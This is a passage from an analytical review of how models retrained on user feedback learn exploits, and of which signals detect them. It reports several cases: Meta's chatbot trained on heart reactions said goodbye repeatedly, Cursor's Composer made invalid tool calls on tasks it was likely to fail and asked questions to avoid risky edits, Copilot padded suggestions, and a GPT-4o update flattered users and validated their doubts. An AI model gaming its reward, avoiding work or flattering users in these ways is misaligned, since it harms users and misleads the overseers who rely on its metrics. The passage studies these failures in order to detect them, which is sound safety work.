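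However, the figures that Meta published for each release do not show the spike. The share of replies with an emoji was 20.2% at V10, 15.9% at V11 and 16.7% at V12, and there are no emoji figures for later releases. An alarm based on these numbers would not have gone off. A standard coding benchmark dropped by 7.4 points at V12, but it also dropped by 6.8 points at V14.

Engagement is also only a proxy for benefit to users. A character that makes conversations hard to end would score well on engagement depth. Meta's annotators choose the more engaging reply, so neither the evaluator nor the A/B test distinguishes engagement from benefit. Nie and colleagues list no blind human comparisons between versions after V7.

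New features can also hide a decline. V9 raised breadth by 1.73%, and Nie and colleagues attribute a 1.7% rise to image generation, which V9 introduced. Any improvement in the replies can therefore have added very little, and a small decline would have gone unnoticed. A team that adds a feature and retrains the model at the same time should test the two changes separately.

### Training a chatbot to earn heart reactions

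Another Meta team, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would add a heart to a reply, which happens about once in 1,000 replies. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, all with rewards for helpfulness and safety. Two versions also had a reward for predicted hearts, with a weight of 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

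| Weight of heart reward | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. Han and colleagues use this comparison to explain the failure, but a team could make the same comparison before training.

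The reward model predicted hearts accurately. Han and colleagues had tested it on ten earlier models, none of them trained to earn hearts, and found a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the change in hearts from live users. It also correctly predicted that the new versions would earn more hearts. The mistake was treating hearts as a measure of quality, so comparing predicted hearts with actual ones could not reveal the exploit.

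The problem did show up in the helpfulness score, which came from a second reward model trained on experts' choices. That model was also part of the training reward, so it was not an independent reference. Reply length changed by no more than 2%, so an alarm on length would not have detected the exploit.

Han and colleagues saw no reward hacking in the version with the smaller weight, but it used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In a sample of 2,000 replies from each version, the rise in "bye" would be 3.5 standard errors. The live test, with a million prompts per version, only just detected the 9.7% rise in hearts (p = 0.034). A team that knows which habit to count therefore needs far less data to detect it than to detect a change in user metrics.

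A team can learn which habit to count by training one version with an exaggerated reward weight. The exploit will be easier to spot in that version's replies, and the team can then count it in the version it plans to release. Han and colleagues' comparison supports this approach, but it doesn't show how early the warning would come, because the three versions were alternatives, not successive releases.

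### Coding assistants that avoided or padded their work

Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, much faster than Meta retrains its characters. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the five-hour cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model, turns the users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs tests and ships the new version if they reveal no significant regression.

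Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example brought no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how the team noticed the problem or how common the invalid calls were.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits began to drop steeply. Cursor noticed this through routine monitoring and changed the reward, after which the rate stabilised. Cursor doesn't report an alarm threshold, a lead time, or whether users had already been harmed.

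Measures of satisfaction can improve while a model avoids work. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, Cursor found that agents' edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson and colleagues do not link these gains to either exploit, but an exploit could produce similar gains.

Suppose an agent edits code for 100 requests. Users keep 54 of 60 easy edits and 20 of 40 risky ones, so 74% of edits survive. If the agent then asks a question instead of making 30 of the risky edits, users keep 59 of 70 edits. The survival rate rises to 84%, although users end up with 15 fewer useful edits. Dividing kept edits by all requests would show the decline, from 74% to 59%.

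Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are less likely to succeed when real users supply the reward, because people trying to get work done notice failures, and each exploit then serves as a bug report. This is plausible for a program that has to run, but less so when users enjoy the exploit or can't see the damage.

A limit on falling edit rates would not catch an agent that makes the opposite error and changes code the user only asked about. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test for this error. The team trained Composer 2 in simulated sessions and monitored it for unexpected habits. They found that the model left long passages of reasoning in code comments and used only the terminal instead of its other tools. The team adds further rewards when it sees such habits.

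GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimised Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type, for the share of suggestions that users accept. It later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. An early version trained with RL then made the opposite error, producing long suggestions full of comments, and GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

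GitHub now also counts the characters that users accept and keep. This measure could reward padding too, if users don't delete the comments. GitHub gives no figures for the exploit and doesn't say which signal revealed it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, passed most of the company's checks but made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes several changes made at once, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

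Before launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no evaluation in its release process tracked it. The company launched the model because the users had responded positively.

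OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on the same signal as the reward. OpenAI's tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with usage and users' choices between replies. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more and also do better in the test, and a larger test would not correct this bias.

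The expert testers' unease was the only reported warning before launch. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about a release that turned out well, so we don't know how reliable the warning was. OpenAI now plans to treat such judgments as grounds for blocking a launch.

A vague impression can also prompt a specific test. A team could ask the old and new models 200 questions twice, once neutrally and once with a mistaken opinion from the user, and count how often the opinion changes the answer. If the rate rose from 10% in the old model to 20% in the new one, the difference would be 2.8 standard errors. The test needs 800 replies and no live users. It would also have tested the combined update, while separate tests of each change could miss an effect that appeared only when the changes were combined.

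Engagement would not have been a safe substitute for ratings, because heavier use doesn't show that a new version is better for its users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions at scale*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had optimised ChatGPT to increase interaction. The newspaper identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to the chatbot. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. These cases don't establish how common such harm was or what part training played in each.

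### A verbal habit that spread across releases

In a later case, OpenAI measured a habit months before it understood the cause. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar, and the company investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The team did not find these levels especially alarming.

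Both words became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the team counted them by personality setting. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT. The team then compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, a reward for sounding nerdy scored the outputs with creature words higher. The reward came from OpenAI's training for the personality, not from user ratings, but it had the same kind of flaw as a biased evaluator.

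OpenAI applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of creatures rose at nearly the same relative rate outside it. Some of the model's outputs had entered the data that later models learned to imitate. OpenAI retired the personality in March and removed the reward. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause, and it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Removing a faulty reward is therefore not enough if the saved training data still contain examples of the habit.

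The count gave several months' warning that the habit was growing, but it didn't measure how much the habit mattered. No fall in quality was measured, since a goblin in a metaphor is usually harmless. Both comparisons that identified the cause could have been made in November, without anyone first deciding whether the words were harmful. A sharp rise in a harmless habit can justify such a check, because the same reward may also favour harmful habits.

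### A small model that learned from polite users

No company appears to have published a long record of a model that learned from users' reactions until it failed. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated such histories with small Qwen3 models, in 127 runs lasting up to a year. In most runs, a model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online store. Every night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted, and it was regularly tested on 50 tasks it never trained on.

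The choice of judge made a large difference. Models started at about 13 out of 100. When the true outcome was the judge, they averaged 63 after 14 days. When the model judged itself, they reached 55 after a week and then fell to 27. Letting the model see the user's words did not prevent this decline. In five runs of a year each where the self-judging model could see those words, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to its starting level by day 14 and ended at 5. A team that tested only the first week would have seen steady improvement.

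Kongsilp also trained a separate model to judge attempts from users' reactions, and kept it fixed so the shopping model could not change its own judge. One version of the judge scored politeness as approval. In one case the shopping model bought nothing, the user thanked it for trying and left, and the judge gave the reaction the top score with a confidence of 0.92. Three of five runs with this version fell to between 0 and 3 points after one night's training, because the few attempts they trained on included one to three such failures.

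Checking the first night's training data for failed attempts would have given early warning of every complete collapse. Across the 20 runs that used some version of the reader, seven models were trained on a failed attempt that night. Six of those seven later scored between 0 and 3, and no other run ended that low. The check would have raised one false alarm among the 14 runs that did not collapse completely.

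The rule would also have taken little effort to follow, because each model learned from at most six attempts that night. It would not apply directly to a product that trains on thousands of examples, where a few failures do little damage. But a product team can have experts check a random sample of the accepted examples before each training run.

Clean training examples did not guarantee lasting success. A later version of the reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for approval, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. Four of the five runs using this later version scored 53 to 60 on day 14 but 9 to 22 on day 60, although at most 10% of their training examples were failures. They learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 in the runs judged by the true outcome. Kongsilp could not establish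 why their scores fell, so regular exams are needed as well as audits of the training data.

The reader also failed when users could not see the result. In simulated customer service, customers thanked the agent without knowing whether it had changed their booking correctly. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks solved by models with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 23% to 4%. The share also fell, to 13%, for models trained on true outcomes, so bad examples were not the only cause.

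Across 97 of the 14-day shopping runs, the share of failures among a model's training examples had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final score. Kongsilp notes that this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can supply only failures. The collapse may also differ from exploitation as defined here, since most of the collapsed shopping models stopped buying anything, which looks more like damage from mislabelled examples than a learned way to earn approval. All the users were simulated, and real users may be less polite.

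### Cases against indicators

Companies choose which failures to publish. They can't describe exploits that nobody noticed, and they have little reason to write about a warning sign that appeared in a healthy release. Most accounts also come from people who already knew the cause, which makes the relevant signal look more obvious than it was. The table below therefore can't show detection or false-alarm rates, and many "observed" entries in one column may only mean that a check is easy to describe.

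None of the company accounts in the table reports how KL divergence, disagreement within a reward-model ensemble, calibration or output diversity changed during the failure. The *Composer 2* report comes closest, but it describes a healthy run. In that run, the share of problems solved by at least one of several attempts rose together with average success, which is evidence against harmful narrowing.

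In the table, "observed" means the signal changed along with the failure, "absent" means the team looked at the signal and saw no warning, and "not run" means the company says it had no check for it.

| Case | Second score or true outcome | Count of habits or actions | Reports from people | Live user metrics | Uncertainty, KL, calibration or diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's V12 | Observed before the user test | Emoji figures conflict | Not reported | Observed in the test | Not reported |
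| Meta AI's heart reward | Observed | Observed for "bye", absent for length | Observed by reading replies | Absent: hearts rose | Not reported |
| Composer's broken tool calls | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Composer's avoided edits | Not reported | Observed | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Copilot's extra comments | Not reported | Observed, without figures | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
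| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Absent | Not run | Observed before launch | Absent in the test, observed after launch | Not reported |
| ChatGPT's goblins | Not reported | Observed months ahead | Observed | Not reported | Not reported |
| Small model, polite shoppers | Observed on the first night | Observed: purchases fell | Not reported | Absent: users gave thanks | Absent: the reader was confident |
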